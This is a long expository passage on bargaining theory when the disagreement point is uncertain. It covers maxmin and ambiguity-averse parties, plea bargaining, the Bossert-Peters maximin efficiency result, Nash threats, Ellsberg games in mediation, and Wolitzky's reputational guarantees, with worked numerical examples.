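Bargaining theorists routinely set the disagreement point to zero, which is harmless when it means subtracting the same number in every state. But the convention makes it easy to subtract what a trial would have paid in each state, which is the wrong comparison because it turns the settlement into a different act with a different worst case. A firm makes the same mistake when it judges a deal by its incremental profit over having no deal and then looks for the scenario in which that increment is smallest.

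A party should judge a settlement by its gain over the disagreement outcome when that difference is what the party will keep. Suppose a claimant has promised to pay an investor whatever a court awards in a test case, and then settles one of many identical claims shortly before the court decides. The claimant ends up with the settlement minus the award, so applying the maxmin rule to that amount gives the worst-case gain. A manager whose superiors will compare the settlement with the later verdict has a similar incentive.

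Some parties treat disagreement as the default and leave it only for something better under every distribution they consider possible. These parties also use the 0.56 figure in the lawsuit, but they are not maxmin agents. If 0.5 were the default and a trial the alternative, they would keep the 0.5, since the trial might be worth only 0.24. Their choice between the two depends on which is the default, whereas a maxmin agent takes the 0.5 either way.

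### Plea bargaining

In plea bargaining, the disagreement outcome is a trial, which is uncertain and has high stakes for the defendant. Segal and Stein argue that an ambiguity-averse defendant facing a jury inflates the probability of conviction, while the prosecution does not. Prosecutors try many cases and care about their overall conviction rate, so ambiguity about any single verdict matters little to them. According to Segal and Stein, prosecutors can exploit this asymmetry to force defendants into harsh plea bargains.

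In an invented example, a conviction means ten years in prison and an acquittal means none. The prosecutor puts the chance of conviction at 50% and so expects five years. The defendant thinks the chance is between 30% and 70% and cares only about the number of years. A maxmin defendant treats a trial as equivalent to a seven-year sentence, so both sides would accept a plea anywhere between five and seven years, even if trials cost nothing. A defendant who instead judged a plea by its worst-case gain over a trial would refuse any plea above three years, because the trial might offer a 70% chance of acquittal. Segal and Stein's account therefore depends on the defendant comparing the plea with the worst-case trial.

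Accepting a harsh plea does not by itself show that a defendant is averse to ambiguity. Someone who dreads ten years in prison more than twice as much as five would also accept some pleas above five years to avoid a known 50% chance of ten.

### Settling now or waiting

The uncertainty may clear up while the parties can still settle. In the lawsuit, a preliminary ruling might reveal who would win before the parties have spent much on lawyers. They therefore have to decide whether to settle before or after the ruling.

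Chun and Thomson (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, worked with a condition for this choice called disagreement-point concavity. The parties know the feasible set S, but the disagreement point will be d with probability t and e otherwise. A solution F satisfies the condition if every party does at least as well by settling now, on the basis of the average disagreement point, as it expects to do by waiting:

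F(S, td + (1 − t)e) ≥ tF(S, d) + (1 − t)F(S, e).

The egalitarian solution always satisfies this condition. Let g(d) be the largest equal gain the parties can have over d. They can reach the point that adds g(d) to each party's payoff at d, and the point that adds g(e) to each party's payoff at e. Because S is convex, they can also reach the average of these two points, so the largest equal gain over the average of d and e is at least the average of g(d) and g(e).

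The Nash solution can violate the condition. Suppose the frontier is y = 1 − x², where x is party 1's utility and y is party 2's, and the disagreement point is equally likely to be (0, 0) or (0.5, 0). If the parties wait to learn which it is, party 1 gets 0.577 in the first case and 0.768 in the second, an average of 0.672. Settling now using the midpoint, (0.25, 0), would give it 0.667. Party 2 would get 0.556 by settling now and expects 0.539 from waiting, so party 1 prefers to wait and party 2 prefers to settle now.

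The Nash solution satisfies the weaker condition that if two disagreement points lead to the same agreement, so does every point between them. At the Nash agreement, the slope of the frontier has to match the ratio of the parties' gains, so the disagreement points that lead to a given agreement lie on a straight line, or fill a wedge if the agreement is at a corner. *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (Chun and Thomson, 1990) treats this case separately. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) characterizes a family of "linear solutions" that includes both the Nash and the egalitarian solutions. *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem* (2021) shows that a weakened form of disagreement-point concavity helps single out Kalai's proportional solutions, in which the parties' gains always have the same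 ratio.

All these conditions use a probability t to average the possible disagreement points, but maxmin parties may not have a single such probability. In the lawsuit, the ruling will leave a disagreement point of (0.8, 0) or (0, 0.8), and every average of these two points adds up to 0.8. If both parties have the prior set from 0.3 to 0.7, their worst-case fallbacks are (0.24, 0.24), which add up to only 0.48, so no single probability of winning gives both numbers.

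One can still compare settling now with waiting for the ruling. After the ruling, the likely winner has a fallback of 0.8 and the parties split the remaining 0.2 equally, so they end up with 0.9 and 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 to each party under known even odds, the same as settling, but only 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 under the prior set.

For the egalitarian solution, a short calculation extends this to any convex feasible set with free disposal, provided that the parties share a prior set and use worst-case fallbacks:

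1. Let v be the vector of worst-case fallbacks. By settling now, a party gets its own fallback plus the equal gain g(v).
2. By waiting, the party gets its disagreement payoff plus g(d), where d is whatever disagreement point occurs. Let p be the distribution that is worst for its disagreement payoff. The value of waiting is at most the expectation under p, which is its fallback plus the expected value of g(d).
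3. By the convexity argument above, the expected value of g(d) is at most g evaluated at the average of d under p.
4. Every party's fallback in v is at most its average payoff under p, since p is in the shared prior set. Lower disagreement payoffs leave room for a larger equal gain, so g(v) is at least as large as the bound in step 3.

So no party prefers to wait. The shared prior set matters in step 4. If each party to the lawsuit were sure it had a 70% chance of winning, they could not agree on a fixed settlement now, but each would expect 0.66 from settling after the ruling.

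Parties who look at worst-case gains also prefer to wait. Settling now for 0.5 gives each a worst-case gain of −0.06, while settling after the ruling gives each exactly 0.1 more than its fallback, whoever wins. They would sign a contract today that paid 0.9 to whichever party the ruling favored, even though they cannot agree on any fixed division.

*Bargaining over Risky Assets* describes the same loss from delay in a model where the parties do not discount the future and the total does not shrink. As uncertainty about an asset's dividends resolves, contracts that would have insured both parties become unacceptable to one of them, until no insurance is left. The parties agree early because they fear losing these contracts. In the lawsuit, both parties would accept an even split before the ruling, but a party that has learned it would win 0.8 at trial will refuse it.

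### Rules that protect the smallest gain

Worst-case gains are more natural to use when parties choose a bargaining rule in advance. For example, partners in a long project might agree on how to divide future contracts before they know what outside offers each of them will have. Bossert and Peters (1999) analyze this problem for any number of parties in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*. The feasible set S is fixed and known, but the disagreement point will be either d or e, and the parties know nothing about which is more likely. They will apply the solution F once they find out, so party i will gain either Fᵢ(S, d) − dᵢ or Fᵢ(S, e) − eᵢ. Each party values the rule by the smaller of its two possible gains.

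They call F *maximin efficient* if no alternative pair of agreements, x for d and y for e, would raise every party's smaller gain. The condition must hold for every feasible set and every pair of disagreement points. They also assume that S is convex and that whenever one party gives something up, all the others can gain.

A similar condition on final utilities, instead of gains, would be too strong. Suppose F picked two different points on the frontier for d and e. The parties' worst-case utilities would then form a point below the frontier, so some single agreement, used in both cases, would give every party more than its worst-case utility. An efficient rule would therefore have to pick the same agreement for every disagreement point, and for some disagreement points one party would refuse it. (This argument is a supplement to the paper.) Using gains avoids this problem because they are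 measured relative to what each party would get without an agreement.

Bossert and Peters prove that a solution is maximin efficient exactly when it is Pareto optimal and the gains are *ordered*, meaning that for any two disagreement points, one gives every party at least as large a gain as the other point does.

Suppose first that F is not Pareto optimal for some disagreement point d. Then some agreement is better for both parties. The condition also covers the case where e equals d, so using that agreement raises both worst-case gains.

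Next, suppose the gains are not ordered. Party 1 gains more if the disagreement point is d, and party 2 gains more if it is e. Party 1's worst case is then e, and party 2's is d. Party 1 can give up some of its gain under d in return for more under e, and as long as the changes are small, both parties' worst-case gains rise.

Finally, suppose F is Pareto optimal and its gains are ordered, with the smaller gains at d. Then d is the worst case for both parties. A better pair of agreements would have to give both of them more than F does at d, which Pareto optimality rules out.

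This result determines the form of the solution. For a fixed S, any two gain vectors that F produces at different disagreement points are ordered, so together the vectors form a path along which no party's gain falls. The agreement for a given disagreement point is where this path meets the frontier when the origin of the path's coordinates is placed at that point. Bossert and Peters call such rules *generalized monotone path solutions* and prove, as their main theorem, that they are the only maximin efficient rules. The simplest example is the egalitarian solution, whose path is a straight line along which all gains are equal.

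Some of these rules are hard to accept. The rule that follows the path (t, t − 1) is maximin efficient, but party 2 always gains one unit less than party 1, so it falls below its disagreement payoff if there is too little to share. Requiring that no party ever lose from the agreement confines the path to non-negative gains, but the path can still differ for every feasible set. If the solution must also depend only on the gains available above the disagreement point, the path must be the same for all feasible sets, which leaves the ordinary monotone path solutions. In *Bargaining under Uncertainty and the Monotone Path Solutions*, Bossert, Nosal and Sadanand (1996) had earlier applied the same criterion to problems with an uncertain feasible set and also arrived at monotone paths.

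### Where the Nash solution falls short

The Nash solution is Pareto optimal, so it can fail only by producing unordered gains. The earlier frontier, y = 1 − x² for x above 0, gives an example when the disagreement point is either (0, 0) or (0.5, −1). (Bossert and Peters's assumptions require the frontier to keep sloping down near x = 0 and to its left, which takes a slight change that does not affect the figures below.) With (0, 0), the Nash solution maximizes x(1 − x²), giving x = 0.577. With (0.5, −1), it maximizes (x − 0.5)(2 − x²), giving x = 1. The table compares the resulting gains with those of other rules, listing party 1's gain first.

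| Rule | Gains over (0, 0) | Gains over (0.5, −1) | Worst-case gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.577, 0.667) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0.667) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.618, 0.618) | (0.511, 0.978) | (0.511, 0.618) |
| Egalitarian | (0.618, 0.618) | (0.658, 0.658) | (0.618, 0.618) |
| Agreements at x = 0.55 and x = 1.05 | (0.55, 0.698) | (0.55, 0.898) | (0.55, 0.698) |

Under the Nash solution, party 1's worst case is (0.5, −1), and party 2's is (0, 0). The agreements in the last row shift some utility toward each party in its own worst case, raising both worst-case gains. Both parties also do better under these agreements than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The egalitarian solution does not beat the Nash solution for both parties, because it gives party 2 a smaller worst-case gain.

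The problem does not arise when utility is money and the parties can divide a fixed sum freely. The Nash solution then gives each party half the surplus, so their gains rise and fall together. The Nash solution can favor different parties at different disagreement points only if the frontier is curved.

The theorem concerns a rule that the parties apply after they learn the disagreement point. If maxmin parties settle beforehand, using their worst-case fallbacks as the disagreement point, they face one ordinary bargaining problem, and the Nash solution is as efficient for them as for anyone else.

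Bossert and Peters's parties also know nothing about how likely each case is. They look only at the smaller gain, which is the maxmin rule when the prior set contains every distribution over the two cases, including certainty of either one. With a narrower set, even the egalitarian solution can be inefficient. Suppose that in the example each case has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. Both parties then weight the first case by 0.7, and the egalitarian solution is worth 0.630 to each. Agreeing on x = 0.63 in the first case and x = 1.14 in the second would be worth 0.633 to party 1 and 0.632 to party 2. Party 1 gives up less utility for each unit party 2 gains in the second case, where the frontier is steeper, and both parties now give that case enough weight to make the trade worthwhile. A drug firm with a range of 30% to 60% is in this position, so ordered gains are not enough to make its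 bargaining rule efficient.

Monotone path solutions, including the egalitarian solution, depend on the units of utility unless the path runs along an axis, which gives one party the whole gain. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) shows that no procedure can be both efficient and egalitarian if each party privately knows its own disagreement payoff and every combination of payoffs is possible. Ordered gains protect parties from shared ignorance, but they help less when one party knows something the other does not.

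### Optimism and regret

Bossert and Peters show that no solution is efficient for optimistic parties, who value a rule by its larger possible gain, even if d and e are the same point. Starting from any agreement, the parties can switch to one that favors party 1 in the first case and party 2 in the second. Each party counts only its favorite case, so both believe they have gained. In the lawsuit, they would replace an even split with 0.6 for party 1 in one case and 0.6 for party 2 in the other, and then do the same with larger shares. If no agreement may leave anyone worse off than disagreement, this process has a limit, and some solutions are efficient. These include dictatorial solutions, in which one party takes as much as it can without leaving the others worse off than disagreement.

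Regret is a more useful alternative. A party's regret is the gap between what it gets and the most it could have had without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. These maximum utilities form the *utopia point*, which is normally out of reach. If each party wants to minimize its largest regret, the efficient solutions follow a path from the utopia point down to the frontier. *Minimax Regret and Efficient Bargaining Under Uncertainty* (Peters and Bossert, 2001) shows that the criterion yields a class of such solutions for two bargainers but only dictatorial solutions for more than two.

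One difficulty with adding a third party is that equalizing regrets can leave someone worse off than under disagreement. Suppose the disagreement point is zero for everyone, and the feasible utilities satisfy u₁ + u₂ + 10u₃ ≤ 1. The most each party could get is 1, 1 and 0.1, respectively. On the frontier, equal regrets mean that each party falls short of its maximum by 1/6, which leaves the third party at −0.067, below its disagreement payoff. With only parties 1 and 3, each regret would be 1/11, and both parties would gain.

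Peters and Bossert recover a positive result for any number of parties by making the regret criterion independent of the units of utility, such as by measuring each party's regret as a fraction of its largest possible gain. In the example with three parties, equal fractional regrets give each party a third of its maximum, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. That solution fails the test on worst-case gains, but for two parties it passes the test on fractional regret. Under this solution, both parties always have the same fractional regret, so they agree on which case is worst, and neither can reduce its regret in that case without increasing the other's.

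## Disagreement outcomes that the other side chooses

Unlike a court, the other party has a stake in the settlement. If wage talks fail, the union decides whether to strike, and the employer decides whether to close the plant. Disagreement is then a game, and its value to each party depends on how that party expects the other to play.

If a maxmin agent knows nothing about how the other side will act, its prior set contains every distribution over the other side's acts, so it values each of its plans by the worst the other side could do. The value of its best plan is its security level, the most it can guarantee whatever the other side does. Game theorists more often assume equilibrium play, in which each party correctly predicts how the other will act and responds in its own interest. Nash proposed a third approach, based on threats.

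### Three disagreement points for one game

In an invented example, a company controls a river upstream of a farmer, and utility equals money. If they fail to agree, the company can leave the river alone, which gives each of them 1, or divert it, which gives the company 0 and the farmer −3. The farmer can do nothing about either. If they agree, they have 4 to divide as they like. The company's share under the Nash solution is (4 + d₁ − d₂)/2, where d₁ is the company's disagreement payoff and d₂ the farmer's. This is the formula from the lawsuit, scaled up to a total of 4.

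| Basis of the disagreement point | Company | Farmer | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 1 | 1 | (2, 2) |
| Nash's optimal threat | 0 | −3 | (3.5, 0.5) |
| Security levels | 1 | −3 | (4, 0) |

In equilibrium, the company leaves the river alone after talks fail, because 1 is better than 0. Both parties expect this, so they split the surplus of 2 evenly.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to parties that can threaten each other. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games With Contracts*, describe his model as a two-stage game. Each party first chooses a threat, which it will carry out if they do not agree. The Nash solution then divides the gains, with the outcome of the two threats as the disagreement point. A party therefore picks its threat for its effect on the settlement. Diverting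 the river lowers the company's payoff by 1 and the farmer's by 4, so the threat raises d₁ − d₂ from 0 to 3 and the company's share from 2 to 3.5. Threatening to divert it only with some probability would raise the share by proportionally less. The settlement is always efficient, so whatever one party gains by changing its threat, the other loses. All equilibria of the threat game therefore give the same payoffs.

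The weak point of this model is enforcement. Once talks have failed, the company gains nothing by diverting the river, so the farmer may doubt that it would. Abreu and Pearce address this by letting the parties act while they bargain. In each round, both choose an action and a demand. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy. A rational party can imitate a type that always demands its share under Nash's theory and carries out its threat until the other side gives in. As the chance of stubborn types goes to zero, this secures almost the full Nash share in every equilibrium. In the river example, the company would divert the water every season and demand 3.5 a season. The result depends on stubborn types announcing their strategies truthfully. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) support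 the same solution by developing a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue. They also find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly.

The company's security level is 1, since it can leave the river alone, and the farmer's is −3. Starting from (1, −3), each party gains 3, so the company gets the whole 4. But the two security levels cannot occur together, because the company gets 1 only by leaving the river alone, and then the farmer also gets 1. Even if the company chose at random, the expected payoffs would lie on the line between (1, 1) and (0, −3), which does not pass through (1, −3). Each level is correct as a guarantee, but the two are based on different actions by the company.

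A farmer who fears every possible act therefore concedes more than the company could extract with its best threat. Making that threat lowers the company's disagreement payoff from 1 to 0, and that drop alone reduces its settlement payoff by 0.5. The farmer's fear lets the company avoid this loss without committing to anything, or even having thought of diverting the river.

If one party is passive, security levels always favor the active party at least as much as Nash's threats do, because no single act can make d₁ − d₂ larger than the active party's highest payoff minus the passive party's lowest. If both can do harm, the effects of their fears on the settlement may cancel out. Suppose the farmer can also spend 1 to reduce the company's payoff by 4. The equilibrium disagreement point is still (1, 1), the security levels are (−3, −3), and Nash's threats lead to (−4, −4), but the settlement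 is (2, 2) in all three cases. Nash's threats leave both parties below their security levels because each has also committed to paying for its own attack.

### Deliberate ambiguity

Game theory has long allowed players to hide their intentions by acting at random with known odds. *Ellsberg Games and the Strategic Use of Ambiguity* (Sass 2013), a thesis based partly on joint work with Frank Riedel, also lets them use devices with unknown odds. For example, a player could base its action on a draw from an urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which between 30 and 50 are red. No player, including the one drawing, knows the exact number. In an Ellsberg equilibrium, each player chooses a set of probabilities for its own acts, all players evaluate the result with the maxmin rule, and none can do better by choosing a different set.

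An ambiguity-averse player gains nothing directly from such an urn, because some device with known odds always gives it at least the same worst-case payoff. The urn can help only by changing what the others do. Sass illustrates this with a peace negotiation that Joseph Greenberg devised in 2000. Country A chooses war or peace, and if it chooses peace, country B then makes the same choice. If war breaks out, a superpower acting as mediator punishes one country and supports the other, without knowing which of them started it. The payoffs, for A, B and the mediator in that order, are:

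| | Mediator punishes A | Mediator punishes B |
|---|---|---|
| A starts a war | 0, 9, 1 | 9, 0, 0 |
| A chooses peace, B starts a war | 3, 9, 0 | 6, 0, 1 |
| Both choose peace | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

The mediator cannot keep the peace if both countries know the probability p that it will punish A. Starting a war is then worth 9(1 − p) to A and 9p to B. These values add up to 9, but peace gives the two countries only 8 in total, so at least one prefers war. In the only Nash equilibrium, A chooses war half the time, B always chooses war, and the mediator punishes each country with equal probability. War is therefore certain, and the expected payoffs are (4.5, 4.5, 0.5).

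Now suppose the mediator uses an urn that puts the chance of punishing A anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Country A evaluates war as if that chance were 0.7, so war is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 to A. Country B evaluates war as if the chance were 0.3, so war is also worth 2.7 to B. Both prefer the 4 they get from peace. The mediator gets 4 from peace whatever is in the urn, so it has no reason to change its strategy. Sass shows that this works whenever the lowest chance of punishing A is below 4/9 and the highest is above 5/9. With known odds, the mediator can make war less attractive to one country only by making it more attractive to the other, but with ambiguous odds it can make war less attractive to both.

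Greenberg had in mind the US-mediated talks between Israel and Egypt after the 1973 war. Sass cites the memoirs of Henry Kissinger, the American negotiator, for the view that the talks succeeded partly because both sides feared punishment if they broke down. This is one participant's account, and it does not show that either side was averse to ambiguity. If A had been sure that the mediator would blame A, and B had been sure that it would blame B, both would have kept the peace without any ambiguity. Sass notes that several other equilibrium concepts also allow peace in this game. The advantage of the urn is that the countries do not have to disagree about the facts, since both know the same range of odds.

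The tactic can fail if the countries are optimistic. A country that judged war by its best case would value it at 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 and attack. In *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2007) model both optimism and pessimism and find that these attitudes can determine whether a peace process succeeds. They quote Garret FitzGerald, a former prime minister of Ireland, who credited ambiguity on almost every issue with bringing the conflict in Northern Ireland close to its end.

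The river company could not use an urn in this way if the parties played the disagreement game on its own. Diverting the river is strictly dominated, which means another act is better for the company whatever anyone else does. Sass proves that players never use strictly dominated acts in an Ellsberg equilibrium. The mediator's choice is different because punishing the right country gives it 1 instead of 0, and it does not know which country that is.

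### The share a bargainer can guarantee

Suppose two parties are dividing a sum of 1 and get nothing if they don't agree. A party that knows nothing about how the other will behave has a security level of zero, because the other might refuse every offer. In *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, Wolitzky (2012) calculates how much more a bargainer can guarantee itself if it knows that its opponent is rational.

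The bargainer first announces a posture, which specifies what share it will demand at every future moment. With probability ε, it is bound to this posture and can never accept less. Otherwise, it is free to do anything. The opponent cannot tell whether the bargainer is bound. Both then make demands over time, and either can accept the other's demand at any moment. Both discount the future at rate r, so a given share is worth less to them the later they agree. The opponent may hold any belief about the bargainer's strategy that gives the announced posture a probability of at least ε, and it may play any best response to that belief. The bargainer does not know which belief the opponent holds, and it evaluates its own strategy by the worst case. In effect, its prior set contains every distribution over the strategies a rational opponent could use.

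The highest share it can guarantee is

1/(1 − ln ε),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 30% if the chance of being bound is 1 in 10, 13% if it is 1 in 1,000, and 7% if it is 1 in a million. To secure this share, the bargainer demands it at the start and then raises the demand at rate r, as compensation for the delay, until it is asking for everything. Wolitzky compares this to courts that add interest to damages for the time before judgment and to unions that demand pay for strike days.

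The formula follows from asking how long a rational opponent could hold out. Let the demand at time t be xeʳᵗ.

1. An opponent refuses only if it expects to gain by waiting. The belief that makes it hold out longest is that the bargainer is bound with probability exactly ε and will otherwise give up the whole sum at some random time, with concessions just likely enough to make waiting worthwhile.
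2. For this demand, the required rate of concession is r/(xeʳᵗ). A smaller x makes accepting more attractive, so the opponent has to expect a concession sooner. If none comes, it also becomes convinced sooner that the bargainer is bound.
3. It is fully convinced at the time T when the probability of having seen no concession has fallen to ε. Adding up the concession rate until then gives 1 − e⁻ʳᵀ = −x ln ε.
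4. A convinced opponent accepts at once if the demand is still below 1, since waiting will only make the terms worse. The demand reaches 1 when e⁻ʳᵗ = x. The opponent is convinced before that if 1 + x ln ε > x, which means x < 1/(1 − ln ε).

Because the demand grows at the discount rate, its acceptance at any time before it reaches 1 is worth x to the bargainer, valued at the start. A constant demand would guarantee much less, because delay would reduce its value. If the chance of being bound is 1 in 1,000, the best constant demand guarantees only about 5%.

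If both parties can make such announcements, each one's guarantee shrinks only by the probability that the other is bound. If each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bound, the guarantees add up to about a quarter of the total. Knowing that the opponent is rational does not determine how the parties divide the rest. The guarantee disappears, though slowly, as ε, the probability of being bound, goes to zero. Knowing that an opponent is rational is therefore useful only if the opponent also takes the announced demand seriously.

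### How much ignorance is reasonable

It may seem absurd for the farmer to treat the company like the weather, because diverting the river would harm the company's own interests. A party that ignores this gives up its whole share because of an act that a self-interested opponent would not choose.

A maxmin agent does not have to be this ignorant, because its prior set can leave out behavior it considers implausible. In one approach, which Sass attributes to Kin Chung Lo, a player's prior set contains only strategies that are best responses for the opponent. The farmer would then expect the company to leave the river alone, and the settlement would be (2, 2).

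Eichberger and colleagues model players who can be only partly confident in their predictions. In a version of their model without optimism, a player predicts what the opponent will do but gives weight γ to the worst outcome that any act of the opponent could bring, with γ = 1 representing complete ignorance. If the farmer predicts that the company will leave the river alone, disagreement is worth 1 − 4γ to her, and the company's share is 2 + 2γ. The settlement therefore moves from the equilibrium split at γ = 0 to the security-level split at γ = 1. At γ = 0.75, the farmer concedes exactly as much as she would under Nash's threat. The theory derives the prediction, but not γ, from the structure of the game, so it leaves open how much a cautious party should concede.

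Assuming that the opponent is rational does not always determine the disagreement outcome either. Diverting the river is irrational if the company and the farmer meet once, but Abreu and Pearce show that a party can benefit from carrying out a threat that hurts it at first when bargaining continues. A farmer who does not know whether the company is trying to build a reputation cannot rule out the diversion.

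Wolitzky's guarantee also stays the same if the bargainer knows not only that its opponent is rational but also that the opponent knows the bargainer is rational, and so on through any number of steps. Equilibrium models give more definite answers. In a standard one, described in Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, equally patient parties each get half as the chances of being bound go to zero at the same rate, provided that many different stubborn demands are possible. But such models assume that the parties predict each other's strategies correctly. Wolitzky (2012) argues that they may be unable to learn to do this, especially when they bargain only once.

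In some games, narrowing the prior set makes no difference. Sass analyzes a version of matching pennies in which player 1 gets 3 if both players choose heads, 1 if both choose tails, and −1 if they differ. Player 1's security level is 1/3, which it gets in expectation by choosing heads with probability 1/3, whatever player 2 does. If player 1 learns that player 2 chooses heads with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2, its best worst-case payoff is still 1/3, because the range includes 1/3, the probability at which heads and tails both give player 1 an expected payoff of 1/3. Player 1 also gets 1/3 in any equilibrium in which it randomizes. Complete ignorance does not reduce the payoff of a party whose disagreement game looks like this, whereas the farmer loses half of the total by assuming the worst.

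## The Nash solution for maxmin agents: axioms, computation and implied beliefs

Nash's theory needs a disagreement value for each party and a compact, convex set of feasible utilities. Maxmin agents who divide a good have both, since the concavity of V keeps the set convex. Their Nash solution is the point of S that maximizes

(V₁(f) − d₁) × (V₂(f) − d₂),

where dᵢ is the value party i puts on disagreement. Whether this product has the same justification as in Nash's theory depends on what the four axioms mean for parties of this kind.

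### The axioms with worst-case values

Pareto optimality now refers to worst-case values, so a Pareto optimal agreement can still waste some of the good. Suppose the parties have one unit to divide in state 1 and two in state 2, and each party's prior set contains every distribution over the two states. Each party then values an agreement by the smaller of its two shares. Giving each party half a unit in both states is Pareto optimal, although it wastes one unit in state 2. Such waste cannot occur if every distribution in every prior set gives each state a positive probability, because more of the good in any state then raises a party's value. Otherwise, the Nash solution determines the parties' values but not every detail of the agreement.

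Symmetry applies when swapping the parties leaves S and d unchanged. This is a condition on their utilities, so two parties can meet it while holding very different beliefs.

Invariance to rescaling survives because V rescales along with utility. Changing Ann's units multiplies the product of the gains by a constant, so the best agreement stays the same. (The axiom can fail for infra-Bayesian agents, whose offsets are in units of utility.)

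In Nash's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the feasible set shrinks because some agreements are no longer available. With maxmin agents, it can also shrink while every agreement remains available, because one party has become more cautious about some of them. If both parties value the old solution as before, the axiom still requires them to choose it. Thomson's objection also applies here, since the utility pairs that disappeared may mostly have favored the same party.

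Nash's proof applies unchanged because it uses only the shape of S. The proof compares the actual problem with a larger, symmetric one, so the axioms must cover that problem too. When no feasible utility lies below the disagreement point, the larger set can be the triangle u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. Two maxmin agents with linear utility and overlapping prior sets face this triangle when they divide two units and get nothing if they disagree, so the theory covers the larger problem.

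### Different beliefs, same problem

A solution of Nash's kind depends only on the utilities the parties can reach. Driesen and colleagues call this the "welfaristic" assumption and caution that their own results may not hold without it. For maxmin agents, it rules out more information than it does in Nash's theory. Suppose Ann and Ben divide one unit, have linear utility, and get nothing if they disagree. Here are three invented versions of their beliefs about the chance of state 1:

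- Ann is sure it is 0.6, and Ben is sure it is 0.4.
- Ann thinks it is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Ben thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.4.
- Ann is sure it is 0.6, and Ben thinks it is anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

In each version, the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1). Ann and Ben both want a bet only if Ann does better in state 1 and Ben does better in state 2. For these bets, only Ann's lowest chance of state 1 and Ben's lowest chance of state 2 matter. The Nash solution is always (0.6, 0.6), with Ann getting everything in state 1 and Ben getting everything in state 2.

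An arbitrator might object that the gain is imaginary, because the two expected shares add up to 1, not 1.2, whatever the true chance of state 1 is. The arbitrator might also want to treat a party with a firm estimate differently from one with a wide range. Nash's solution cannot take either concern into account, because the feasible set does not record the information it would need. This seems to me a stronger objection to the solution as a recommendation than as a prediction, since two people who both want a bet will probably make it.

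### Finding the agreement

With finitely many states, and prior sets that have finitely many corners, a computer can find the Nash agreement by solving a convex program. It is convenient to replace the product of the gains with the sum of their logarithms, which has its maximum at the same point:

maximize log(t₁ − d₁) + log(t₂ − d₂)

subject to tᵢ ≤ E_p[uᵢ(f)] for each party i and every corner p of Cᵢ, with shares that are never negative and add up to at most the available total in every state.

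The variables are the shares and the two numbers t₁ and t₂. Checking the corners is enough because expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum over Cᵢ occurs at a corner. At the optimum, each tᵢ equals the lowest of its upper limits, which is Vᵢ(f). If the utility functions are concave, any local maximum is a global one.

A range of probabilities for one event has only two corners, but the core of a convex capacity can have one for each ordering of the states, or up to 6 with three states and more than 3.6 million with ten. When there are too many to list, one can start with a few corners, solve the program, find each party's worst distribution at the solution, add these distributions to the list, and repeat until nothing changes.

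The logarithms also make it easy to represent unequal bargaining power, by giving each party's term its own weight. For cases where nobody can settle on the weights, Nakada and Nakamura study a rule that keeps an agreement unless another one beats it under all the weights in a given set, so the rule may select several agreements.

A small case can be solved by hand. Take the second pair of beliefs above, and suppose Ann has a sure 0.4 to fall back on, while Ben has nothing. Let a and b be Ann's shares in states 1 and 2. Ann thinks state 1 is likelier than Ben does, so a should be at least as large as b. Ann's worst case is then a 0.6 chance of state 1, and Ben's is a 0.4 chance of it. Their gains are

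g₁ = 0.6a + 0.4b − 0.4 and g₂ = 0.4(1 − a) + 0.6(1 − b).

As b rises, the sum of the logarithms changes at the rate 0.4/g₁ − 0.6/g₂. If b is neither 0 nor 1, this rate must be zero at the optimum, so g₂ = 1.5g₁. The corresponding rate for a, 0.6/g₁ − 0.4/g₂, is then positive, so Ann should get everything in state 1. Setting a = 1 in g₂ = 1.5g₁ gives 0.6(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.6b, so b = 0.25. Ann values the agreement at 0.7 and Ben values it at 0.45.

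If they could not bet, they would agree on a fixed division of 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben. Ann therefore gains nothing from the bet, and Ben gains 0.15. This happens because, on the stretch of the frontier between (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0), Ben's value is 1.5(1 − t₁), which is 1.5 times what he would get from a fixed division worth the same to Ann. So the bet affects the Nash solution only as a change in the units of Ben's utility would, and Ann's value stays the same.

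### Implied weights and beliefs

The Nash agreement of maxmin agents also maximizes a weighted sum of ordinary expected utilities, with one probability distribution for each party. The derivation uses standard convex analysis and supplements the published results on bargaining. Let x be the Nash solution, with gains gᵢ = xᵢ − dᵢ, both positive.

1. Take any other feasible point y. Since S is convex, the parties can move a small part of the way from x to y. The sum of the logarithms then changes in proportion to (y₁ − x₁)/g₁ + (y₂ − x₂)/g₂. This cannot be positive, because x is already the best point. The Nash agreement therefore maximizes V₁(f)/g₁ + V₂(f)/g₂ over all agreements.
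2. Each V is a minimum over that party's own prior set. The weighted sum is therefore the lowest value of E_p₁[u₁(f)]/g₁ + E_p₂[u₂(f)]/g₂ as p₁ ranges over C₁ and p₂ ranges over C₂.
3. This expression is concave in the agreement and linear in the distributions. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem allows one to exchange the order of maximizing and minimizing. It follows that there are particular distributions p₁ and p₂ for which the Nash agreement maximizes the expression while they stay fixed. They are also worst cases for the two parties at that agreement.

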